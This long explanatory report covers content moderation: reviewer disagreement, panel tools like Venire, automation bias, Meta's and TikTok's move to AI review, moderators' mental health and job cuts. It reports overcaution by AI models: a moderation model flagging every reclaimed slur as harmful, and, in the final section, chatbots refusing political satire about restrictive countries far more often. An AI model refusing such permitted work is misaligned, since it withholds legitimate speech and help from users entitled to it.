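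Models struggle with reclaimed slurs even in languages they cover well. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general models and specialised moderation models on three slurs. Some systems identified reclaimed uses fairly accurately on average but still tended to treat them as hateful or toxic. One specialised model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed example as harmful. A platform that tested only whether a model could spot reclaimed language might therefore deploy one that deletes the posts the exception protects.

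### When reviewers disagree

Disagreement between reviewers gives a rough idea of how often they are wrong, even without a reference set. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree.

In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) know of only two studies that directly measured how often moderators of online communities disagree. In both, moderators judged comments from a large discussion community on Reddit, a site of volunteer-run forums. In one study, two moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments, which implies an average error rate of at least 11.5%. In the other, they disagreed on 13% of 134 comments (the paper's introduction says 16%). Moderators' answers also differed from what had actually happened to the comments 28% of the time in one study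 and 26% in the other.

Some agreement is luck. If two moderators each remove half of all comments at random, they will agree half the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study with 23% disagreement reports a kappa of 0.46, which measures agreement beyond chance. The moderators agreed on 77% of comments and would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so they closed a bit less than half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

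Taking the majority vote of three reviewers removes many mistakes if they make them independently. If each reviewer is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, so an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. At Pinterest, majority voting reduced the share of adult-content violations missed by only 4.0 percentage points. If a single reviewer missed 22.6% of them and errors were independent, three reviewers would have missed 13.0%, a fall of 9.6 points. Unless single reviewers were missing over 40% of violations, they must often have missed the same ones. More votes do little to correct a shared misreading of the policy, and Tian and colleagues recommend retraining reviewers when they agree with each other but not with the specialists.

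### Sending only some cases to a panel

Volunteer moderators have little time to cast three votes on every comment. Koshy and colleagues designed Venire, a tool for Reddit moderators, to pick the cases where extra votes would help most. Its model takes a comment and a moderator's identity and predicts whether that moderator would remove the comment, repeating this for every moderator on the team. This design suits real moderation logs, which usually contain only one decision per comment.

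The software uses the predictions to calculate M, the share of the team that would remove the comment, and D, the probability that two randomly chosen moderators would disagree. If 7 of 10 moderators would remove it, M is 0.7 and D is about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. The moderator handling the case can see the predictions and decide whether to start a panel. Panel members can't see one another's votes until they have voted, and the majority wins. If a moderator decides alone, a pop-up recommends a panel when at least 80% of the team would probably disagree with the decision, or when neither side is predicted to reach 70%.

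The researchers first tried the method on 107,620 comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. In the simulation, one rater made an initial decision. If the case went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. A final decision counted as consistent if it matched the majority of all five raters. The best strategy was to send a case to a panel when the initial decision was far from the predicted majority. When just over 30% of cases went to panels, this strategy was about as consistent as sending every case to a panel.

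Choosing the most controversial cases (those with the highest D) for an extra vote hardly improved consistency. When raters split three to two, an extra vote is almost as likely to side with the minority as with the majority. An extra vote helps far more when one moderator has made an unusual decision on a case that most of the team would find easy.

A more realistic test went less well. The researchers paid 34 people to apply a real rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debate. The model had only 3,280 training comments with one label each, and about 60% of cases had to go to panels to match the results of using panels for every case. The model was 62% accurate at predicting which comments would divide people, the same as human raters who tried to predict this.

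We can work out what this costs in votes. Each panel adds one vote, or two if there is a tie to break.

| Cases sent to a panel | Votes per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 30% | 130 to 160 |
| 60% | 160 to 220 |
| All | 200 to 300 |

Five of the eight moderators in Koshy and colleagues' first interviews worried about workload. Three thought panels would delay decisions, and one of them pointed out that after three days nobody would still be reading the post. Another suggested using panels for appeals, so that the first decision could take effect immediately. One questioned the aim of building consensus, because it takes a lot of effort and agreeing "enough" with a fellow moderator had worked well for years.

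Six moderators then tried Venire on real comments in a test queue, and most found it helpful for learning another community's rules. The test doesn't show how a busy team would use it over months. Venire also measures success by agreement with the majority. A panel would probably have caught the mistake if only one moderator had misread the tram post, but would have confirmed it if most of the team had misread the post the same way.

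### Following the machine's answer

One moderator in the Venire test explained that when unsure about a case that the model seemed certain about, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". This is understandable, but a reviewer who copies the model can't correct it. If reviewers copy its answer in a share c of the escalated cases and judge the others independently, the gain becomes

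share reviewed × (1 − c) × (m − e)

If they copy half the time, the 0.6 points shrink to 0.3, although the platform pays for just as many reviews.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Platforms control how much effort a correction takes. If approving the model's removal takes one click and reversing it requires a written reason, reviewers with a long queue will probably reverse fewer removals.

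Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments with AI advice and found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without evidence of the bias had experts do tasks that fit their jobs, and the other studies of that kind found much weaker evidence of it. Paid moderators are somewhere in between because they know the task well but may have only seconds for each post.

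Advice from a model can also make people fairer. *Power Echoes* (2026) had 50 people judge online conflicts between parties of unequal power, some of them with AI suggestions. Without suggestions, participants showed five biases in favour of the more powerful party. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but amplified one and introduced another. With only 50 participants, the details may not replicate, but a platform should at least check how its model's suggestions affect reviewers' biases.

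A simple precaution is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has decided, as a few of the Venire participants chose to do for themselves. This matters most for random audits, because auditors who see the model's answer and tend to agree with it will underestimate the model's error rate, and any of their labels used for training will repeat its mistakes.

### Meta's move to AI review

Meta is now testing on a very large scale whether models can do better than human reviewers. In 2025, the company wrote that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Its March 2026 plan keeps some decisions for people. The plan also reduces the role of outside moderation companies, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported.

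Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, though the model only has to beat the existing system. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. In early results, the new systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before, and user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%. Software is suited to this work because it can compare far more accounts and web addresses than a person can. These results are weak evidence of whether it can understand a sarcastic post.

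By June 2026, language models were doing about half of the review work that people used to do at Meta, according to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives Meta's target as over 90% by the end of the year "for some content types", but Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes 90% as the target for review tasks in general. If the target covers only some content types, Meta could still leave most of the difficult categories to people.

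Meta defends the change on quality, saying its latest tests show that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "on average" when enforcing its rules and find 10% more actual violations. Doing both would be a real improvement, since moving a threshold normally improves one and worsens the other. But the size of the improvement depends on what Meta counted. If the 13% refers to mistakes per removal, and removals rose by 10%, the number of wrongful removals fell by only about 4% (0.87 × 1.10 = 0.957).

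It is also unclear which model the numbers are for. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Pinterest's results suggest that changing models can shift the share of missed violations by 10 percentage points or more, so Meta would have to repeat its tests after the switch.

According to the same report, Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. A model can still decide better than those reviewers, because one person's isolated mistake has little effect when the model learns from thousands of other decisions. But if most reviewers misread quoted slurs, the model will learn to misread them too.

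In November 2026, Meta employees gave the Guardian a much worse account, summarised in Dupré (2026), *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed, partly because layoffs have left fewer people to fix them. One employee called the situation "a mess", and another said that even people who know someone at Meta have trouble reaching anyone who can help with a nuanced case. Meta replied with the test results and added that people can appeal.

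*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites counts from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase fits the employees' account but doesn't confirm it, because more people may have heard of the group and reported their cases. The totals also don't separate decisions by AI from decisions by people, or wrongful takedowns from justified ones.

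### How both accounts could be true

The employees describe the kinds of posts that are moderated incorrectly, while Meta reports an average over all posts. In the invented example below, the model makes exactly 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers on the same 100,000 posts.

| | Posts | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine posts | 90,000 | 3,600 (4%) | 2,250 (2.5%) |
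| Hard posts | 10,000 | 1,400 (14%) | 2,100 (21%) |
| All posts | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,350 |

The hard posts might contain sarcasm or reclaimed slurs, or be written in a language the model handles badly. The model makes 50% more mistakes than people do on these posts, but its overall error rate is still lower because it does better on routine posts, which are much more common. Someone who writes mostly in a language the model handles badly would be worse off, and so would the woman on the tram.

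Employees would also tend to notice the model's mistakes more than those of human reviewers. If a hundred reviewers each make an odd mistake, the complaints are unrelated, but a model that misreads one slang word can remove every post containing it within an hour. An appeal to the same model will probably fail for the same reason. But employees hear mainly about failures. A scam that the software stops generates no complaint, so they could easily overestimate the overall error rate.

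In the example, the platform would make fewer mistakes than under full automation if the model handled the routine posts and people handled the hard ones. The total would be 2,250 + 1,400 = 3,650 mistakes, 27% fewer than with reviewers alone. The platform would have to recognise the hard posts in advance, which is fairly easy when the difficulty is the language and much less easy when it is sarcasm. The reviewers' error rate would rise from 5% to 14% simply because they no longer saw easy posts, and a manager who compared that with the model's 2.5% might wrongly decide to replace them.

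Checking whether something like this is happening at Meta would require both error rates on the same posts, broken down by language and type of rule. It would also help to separate disputed cases from undisputed ones, as *The Gray Area* (2026) does when testing language models on decisions by Reddit moderators. Meta's statement gives only the two averages. In March, Aswad and colleagues, who chair the Oversight Board, welcomed the possible gains, including better moderation in languages with little training data. They also asked Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

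## What does escalation do to moderators' work and health?

When software takes over the routine posts, reviewers are left with harder ones. Their error rate therefore rises, and each hour of their work becomes more demanding even if there is much less work in total.

### The amount of work and the kind of work

On a hypothetical platform, reviewers handle 10,000 cases a day. Of these, 95% are easy and take half a minute each, and 5% are hard and take three minutes each. Then software takes over 95% of the easy cases.

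| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 9,500 | 475 |
| Hard cases | 500 | 500 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 975 |
| Working time | 104 hours | 29 hours |
| Average time per case | 38 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Hard cases as a share of all cases | 5% | 51% |
| Hard cases as a share of working time | 24% | 86% |

The number of cases falls by 90%, but working time falls by only 72%, because the software handles the quick ones. A manager who laid off 90% of the reviewers would leave each remaining reviewer with nearly three times as much work as before.

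Suppose 20 reviewers shared the original work. Each spent a little over five hours a day on cases and saw 25 hard ones. If the platform keeps all 20, each still sees 25 hard cases a day but finishes in under an hour and a half. If it cuts staff in proportion to the drop in working time, five or six people remain, and each sees about 90 hard cases a day. How much harder the job gets therefore depends on staffing as well as the software.

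Keeping targets set before automation can make moderators' work worse. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, cite reports that moderators spend under 30 seconds on each item and that employers expect 98% accuracy. On the invented platform, a quota based on the old average of 38 seconds would be impossible to meet once the average case takes 107. Reviewers would also miss the 98% accuracy target. If they get 99.5% of easy cases and 86% of hard cases right, automation lowers their overall accuracy from 98.8% to 92.6% by leaving them a larger share of hard cases.

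### Volunteers and AutoModerator

Volunteer moderators on Reddit have worked with automation for years. Their main tool, AutoModerator, applies rules the moderators write, such as a list of banned words. Like a learned moderation system, it handles the simple cases and leaves the rest to people.

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators, including the creator of the moderation tool AutoModerator. According to the summary in *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (Wen, Crowe and colleagues, 2024), AutoModerator took over menial tasks and spared moderators some of the emotional strain. But they also had to look for its mistakes and keep updating its rules, which added to the load on the few moderators with the necessary skills.

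Many of AutoModerator's mistakes came from matching words without their context. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) gives the example of posts in 2016 that discussed Donald Trump's comment about grabbing a woman's genitals. AutoModerator would flag these posts for the offensive words, and the frustrated users who wrote them would ask moderators to restore them.

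Later reviews disagree about whether AutoModerator saves work overall. Wen and colleagues write that it significantly reduces the workload, while *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) says it may not, because moderators have to update it constantly and correspond with users it has wrongly banned. Both could be right about different communities. Suppose AutoModerator removes 1,000 posts a day and saves half a minute on each, for a total of 500 minutes. If answering a complaint takes five minutes, 100 complaints would use up the whole saving. A community with crude rules may therefore save no time, while one with precise rules saves a lot because it gets fewer complaints.

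We can't tell from interviews which outcome is more common. Song, Lee and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed Reddit moderators for *ModSandbox* (2022), and found that the moderators still spent a lot of time checking that automated rules worked as intended. But one moderator of two huge picture communities told MIT Technology Review, "I'd be lost without it".

A newer study, *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, measured volunteers' activity in 156 Reddit communities instead of asking them about it. After a community adopted bots, its volunteers did 20.9% more policing, particularly under subjective rules. In larger communities, they also gave users more explanations and suggestions. The extra work was mostly work that needs judgement. Volunteers also stayed longer, which suggests that many of them preferred the new mix of work.

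This is limited evidence about the platforms' paid staff, for two reasons. Communities choose when to adopt a bot and may do so when they expect more work, a bias that statistical methods can only partly correct. More importantly, volunteers can spend the time a bot saves them on posts that interest them, whereas a contractor's employer decides whether to use the saved time for more careful reviews or to employ fewer reviewers.

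### How ill are paid moderators?

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) is one of the better surveys of paid moderators. It covers 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. This 80% response rate makes self-selection much less of a worry than in an earlier online survey by the same research group. The researchers couldn't establish who had received the earlier invitation, so people whom the job had harmed may have been more likely to reply.

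Both surveys used the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire on problems such as anxiety, trauma and risk to oneself over the past week. Each item is scored from 0 to 4, so the maximum total is 40.

| Share of moderators with | Earlier online survey | Survey of one company |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| A CORE-10 score of 13 or more, which is associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
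| Low wellbeing, on a separate scale | 27.4% | 28.8% |

For comparison, Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress. The moderators' average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general population sample. Moderators therefore seem to be more distressed than most people, though the gap with students is fairly modest. The company's moderators were also younger than those in the online survey and mostly worked in Asia, so their lower rates of distress may not be due only to the better response rate.

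These scores are not diagnoses, which require a clinician to examine the person. Suppose, using made-up error rates, that a questionnaire flags 90% of people with depression and 20% of everyone else. In a group where 20% have depression, it would flag 34%, about the same share as in the company survey.

Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, as Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. Lawyers filed reports of the diagnoses in a case against Meta and its contractor Samasource Kenya. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya said many of the moderators were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they had stopped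 moderating.

This is strong evidence that moderators can become seriously and lastingly ill, but it doesn't show how often they do. The lawyers collected the diagnoses for a lawsuit over the harm, so the group probably contains a far higher share of ill people than a random sample of moderators would. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes PTSD in a single moderator seen in Barcelona, which also confirms that the illness occurs but doesn't indicate a rate.

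### Exposure and working conditions

In the company survey, 29% of moderators saw content they found distressing every day. These moderators scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which people can develop from witnessing other people's suffering. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but the two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points on the CORE-10, which looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise.

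Exposure may not be the whole cause. The survey asked about content that moderators found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing. Spence and DeMarco questioned people only once, so they couldn't check whether moderators were unwell before the exposure. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved, so moderating can be better for some people than customer support.

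The pace of work and the type of contract probably affect moderators' health too, although the evidence is mostly testimony. Moderators may have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and make thousands in a shift. In The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, 30 former workers make allegations about conditions at Meta's Kenyan contractor, and court records, internal emails and confidentiality agreements support their allegations. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that moderators on precarious contracts often lacked adequate health benefits. One had to ask the company's full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist.

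None of these studies varied the quota or the contract while keeping the content the same, so we can't separate the effect of watching a violent video from the effect of having to classify it in 20 seconds for low pay.

### Does automation spare people the worst material?

A case can be hard to classify without being distressing, such as a dispute over a sarcastic joke. A video of a beheading is horrible to watch but easy to classify. Whether automation protects reviewers therefore depends on which distressing cases the software can handle.

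On the invented platform, software takes 95% of the easy cases and staff numbers fall in proportion to working time. We can test what happens there if most distressing cases are easy to judge or if most are hard.

| | Distressing cases mostly easy | Distressing cases mostly hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 430 (380 easy, 50 hard) | 295 (95 easy, 200 hard) |
| After automation | 69 | 205 |
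| Per reviewer, before | about 22 | about 15 |
| Per reviewer, after | about 12 | about 37 |

Total exposure falls in both columns, but in the second, each remaining reviewer sees about two and a half times as many distressing cases as before. If a platform cuts staff in proportion to working time, exposure per person falls only when the software removes a larger share of distressing cases than of working time (72% in this example).

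Meta's plans fit the first column better. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a university newsletter on online information, quotes the company as saying that technology is better suited to "repetitive reviews of graphic content". Software can remove copies of a known video without anyone watching it again. But the newsletter adds that AI still has trouble telling violent propaganda from news. New war footage might therefore keep reaching reviewers, who have to watch it closely to decide which it is. Ranking the queue by toxicity would also increase exposure.

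Neither survey of paid moderators compared their exposure before and after automation. Spence and DeMarco doubt that filtering helps much, because people still must review what the software flags. Their objection was reasonable when software mainly flagged posts for people, but it is weaker for newer systems that remove posts on their own. The Reddit study suggests that moderators' work shifts towards enforcing subjective rules, but it measured activity rather than distress.

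Some of the exposure also moves to the annotators who label violent examples for training. *Trauma behind the algorithm* describes their material as similar to what moderators see. RMIT cites a 2023 Time investigation that found Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour for labelling extreme content used to train an earlier ChatGPT model. A platform could report a drop in its moderators' exposure to violence even though a contractor's annotators see more of it.

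### Which protections work?

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. Lewitzka and colleagues tested both in a simulated moderation task, in which 309 online workers judged 32 images, most of them disturbing. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the images blurred, in greyscale or unchanged. Blurring and greyscale made no detectable difference to mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories in the minutes afterwards. People in the blur group reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may partly explain the result.

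In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images, and 70% left them unchanged, often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blur or greyscale did no better on mood or anxiety, and their unwanted memories distressed them more. This may be because more sensitive people chose those options. Yet two thirds of those who chose greyscale said it had softened the images, so a platform that only asked its moderators whether they liked the tool could easily conclude that it worked.

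The experiments used still images, lasted about half an hour and measured only immediate effects. Only about 6% of the participants had any moderation experience. An earlier trial that Lewitzka and colleagues summarise used real moderators, who reviewed normal images for two weeks and greyscale or blurred ones for the next two. Greyscale improved positive mood among 76 moderators, while blurring reduced it among 37, who found the blurring frustrating. Neither changed negative mood. Everyone saw the normal images first, so the improvement with greyscale may only reflect the moderators' expectation that it would help.

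Control over the blur might matter more than the blur itself. In another experiment with mock moderators, people who could adjust the blur with a slider ended up in a better mood than people who saw unblurred images, while a fixed blur had no clear advantage. But adjusting a slider takes time, and a moderator with a 30-second target has little reason to use it. Lewitzka and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between formats, but they checked only 14 images on which nearly everyone agreed. Blurring would probably reduce accuracy more on the doubtful images that software escalates.

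The evidence on training is weaker than it first appears. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025), Savio, Balammal and colleagues, who all work for the contractor TaskUs, followed 311 of its moderators who attended resilience sessions during paid time. The moderators' average secondary trauma score stayed flat, at 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 about a year later, on a scale from 10 to 50. The abstract lists burnout among the scores that declined, but the results show it rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0.

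The study had no comparison group, so we don't know what would have happened without the training. Only 131 of the 311 took a third survey. We can calculate from the published averages that the other 180 started with more secondary trauma (21.8, compared with 20.2 for the 131). Some had left or declined to answer, and others had joined too late for it. Among the 131, secondary trauma rose from 20.2 to 21.2, which was not statistically significant. TaskUs also screens applicants to reduce the risk of psychological harm, so the low scores may be partly due to whom it hires.

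Savio and colleagues mention another attempted remedy, in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. Moderators with at least two years' experience reported more stress afterwards, so even remedies that look harmless need to be tested.

Counselling has mixed results. In the company survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had less secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. This comparison could hide a benefit, because people who feel worse are more likely to seek help. About 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Nearly a third had at least some concern about confidentiality, and those who did were considerably more distressed. Employers should probably make counselling independent of management, since moderators have good reason not to confide in someone who might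 report to their boss.

Many moderators avoid counselling for other reasons. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, some feared traumatising the counsellor with what they had seen, and others wanted to leave work at work. The same review cites a survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Colleagues already know the material, so a moderator doesn't have to worry about shocking them.

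Spence and DeMarco recommend mandatory breaks and rotation between types of content, citing evidence from other high-exposure jobs. They did not test either on moderators. If daily exposure causes the harm, rotation could help even if total exposure stays the same. But it could do more harm if a whole week of violent videos is worse than a few every day.

Rotation also requires milder work, and automation removes much of it. In the second column of the table, 205 distressing cases a day remain. A limit of 15 a day per person would require 14 reviewers instead of five or six, and each would have only about two hours of cases a day. They could spend the rest of their time on appeals or random audits, which a platform needs anyway. The limit would undo much of the staff reduction from automation, though 14 reviewers would still be fewer than the original 20.

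Letting moderators decline certain types of case would have fewer drawbacks if people differ in what upsets them. Someone who can't bear to see animals suffer might cope well with hate speech. None of these researchers tested giving moderators that choice, and it would not help with material that nobody wants to see.

### The job cuts at TikTok and Meta

TikTok has been cutting moderation jobs while automating more of the work. In 2024, when it planned large cuts in Britain, the company told TBIJ that automated technology removed 80% of rule-breaking content (*TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, more than 97% of over 188 million video removals used automated detection.

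Even then, up to 5.6 million removals in three months, or about 62,000 a day, did not involve automated detection. The percentage also leaves out every review in which a moderator left a video up. As with the invented platform's 90%, a platform can't work out how many reviewers it needs from the share of removals alone.

On 22 August 2025, a week before a planned vote on union recognition, TikTok told workers in London that it would cut hundreds of jobs, The Independent reported. About 400 moderators lost their jobs before Christmas, according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing*. Three of them brought a claim for unfair dismissal and breaches of trade union law. TikTok called the case "baseless" and attributed the cuts to a global reorganisation, efficiency and more automation. The case was still undecided when the law firm Collyer Bristow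 wrote about it.

The workers and their supporters dispute that AI was the main reason for the job cuts. A union officer quoted in *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, a press release from Foxglove, a campaign group supporting the workers, said that TikTok had outsourced almost the entire London team. Foxglove also pointed out that TikTok had announced plans to hire hundreds more moderators only two months earlier. The timing makes the union-busting complaint plausible, but TikTok was also cutting similar jobs in other countries, so the union vote can't explain all the cuts.

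The cuts continued in 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reported job losses in Singapore and, citing other media, in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. TikTok planned to create 320 new jobs in Dublin, but about 300 workers would still leave overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). The company announced further lay-offs there in September, according to the same newspaper's *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

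Meta's cuts affect contractors as well as its own staff, in line with its plan to rely less on outside companies. RMIT counts more than a thousand jobs at risk in Dublin, 720 of them at a company that moderates content and trains AI. Meta also ended a contract in February 2026, leaving over 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work.

The companies are not replacing all of these people with software. RMIT mentions that TikTok may move more jobs to business partners, and the journalist Dan Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the platforms are moving part of the work elsewhere while investing in AI. When a company moves a violent video from a reviewer in London to a contractor abroad, total exposure stays the same, but the new reviewer may have less job security and worse access to care.

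Losing the job ends a moderator's exposure, but Kanyanya's patients show that the illness may continue. Moderators who remain will probably see a larger share of hard cases, and they have fewer experienced colleagues to ask about a difficult post or talk to after a disturbing one. They may also be more reluctant to complain about conditions or admit to distress if they expect more job cuts.

None of these reports measured how the cuts affected the health of the remaining staff. A platform could measure this fairly cheaply by logging how many distressing cases each reviewer sees and giving all reviewers a confidential questionnaire before and after a cut. TaskUs already surveys its moderators every six months. If the platform introduced automation in some teams a few months before others, it could also compare the two groups to separate the effect of the software from the effect of unusually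 distressing news.

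## Who decides the rules today, and what does the law require?

Executives at TikTok and Meta probably affected which posts stay up when they cut moderation jobs, because a platform with fewer reviewers has to let software decide more cases. They could do this without changing the rules. At least seven choices affect what happens to a post, and different people make them.

| Choice | Who makes it on a large platform | Who makes it in a volunteer-run community | Who outside can change it |
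|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | policy staff, sometimes top executives | volunteer moderators, within the host site's rules | lawmakers, for illegal content |
| Labels | policy staff, expert reviewers, contractors' annotators | volunteers, through their past decisions | nobody directly |
| Base model | the model's maker, after the platform's engineers or managers pick a model | the host site or the bot's developer | nobody directly |
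| Threshold | engineers and operations managers | volunteers, if their tool has a setting for it | nobody directly, though EU regulators can press very large platforms to reduce a risk |
| Review budget | executives | nobody, since it depends on volunteers' free time | as for the threshold |
| Single case | software or a paid moderator | software or a volunteer | courts and, for Meta, the Oversight Board |
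| Appeal | another moderator, often with software | usually the same team of volunteers | courts and the Oversight Board; certified EU bodies can only advise |

Users tend to blame paid moderators for bad decisions, but moderators have a say mainly in the last two choices. Regulators can influence several of the choices but rarely decide any of them.

Top executives can also bypass their policy staff. In January 2025, Meta announced looser rules and the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. News Sniffer's *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact* (2025) quotes the Oversight Board's complaint that the changes came "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had published nothing about whether it had checked how the changes would affect human rights.

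This is awkward for Meta, because the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says the Board began when people inside Facebook acknowledged that executives should not make such consequential decisions alone. But the Board can bind Meta only on individual cases, so executives could still change the rules for everyone.

### Technical choices that change the rule

In the same announcement, Meta said its software would need much higher confidence before it removed a post. In practice, this lets more posts stay up even if the rules don't change.

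Lowering a threshold has the opposite effect, and it can undo much of a written exception. Suppose the rules allow people to quote a slur to condemn it, and 200 people each publish a post that does so. The model scores 20 of the posts at 0.90 or more, 100 between 0.70 and 0.89, and 80 lower. If the software removes posts that score 0.90 or more and reviewers judge the rest correctly, 10% of these people lose their posts. If an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.70, 60% do, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

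If the policy team had announced that the company would now delete most quoted slurs, there would have been a public argument. The engineer's change has the same result, but people inside the company see it as a shorter review queue.

Choices about labels can matter as much. Suppose three annotators label each training post, and 40% of all annotators would call a certain kind of post a violation. If the engineers count a post as a violation when at least two of the three say so, about 35% of these posts get that label. If one vote is enough, about 78% do. Someone may choose the one-vote rule to get more examples of violations for training, and the model will then learn a stricter rule than the policy team wrote.

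The annotators may also not know the language well. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for the American digital-rights group EFF, cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology on datasets in languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. The labels were inconsistent and inaccurate, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke the languages. Companies' hiring decisions therefore partly determine the rules applied to Kiswahili speakers.

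The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues that platforms should build free expression into their tools early, because a system is hard to overhaul once it runs at massive scale.

### What a bought-in model brings with it

A platform that uses another company's language model also gets that company's choices about training data and what the model should refuse to do. Neumann and colleagues pointed out that the maker's instructions take priority over the platform's policy. Meta began making those choices itself when it moved from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, but most platforms can't afford to build a leading model.

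The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked at one kind of choice that may come with a model. In March 2026, the researchers sent seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers repeated each request five times and got 13,524 usable responses.

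| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or write a satirical poem about it | 94% | 92% |

The models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write political criticism when the target was in a restrictive country. They were no more reluctant to give opinions about those countries, so general caution doesn't explain the gap. The researchers sent every request from Australia, so the user's location doesn't explain it either. Some refusals cited the law of the country concerned, but the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused.

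The models differed widely. Grok 4 Fast never refused to write critical material, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of such requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. The figures for some other models are unreliable. For example, the study's text lists DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate for permissive places as 4%, but one of its tables lists 0% for every such place. Swapped model names would explain several of these mismatches. The overall figure of 14% still seems reliable, because the table gives almost the same average whichever model each row belongs to.

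The Board couldn't determine the cause. Restrictive laws are probably not the whole cause, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. The study covers only ten places, which the researchers chose deliberately, so even with thousands of responses it provides limited evidence about the world's governments.

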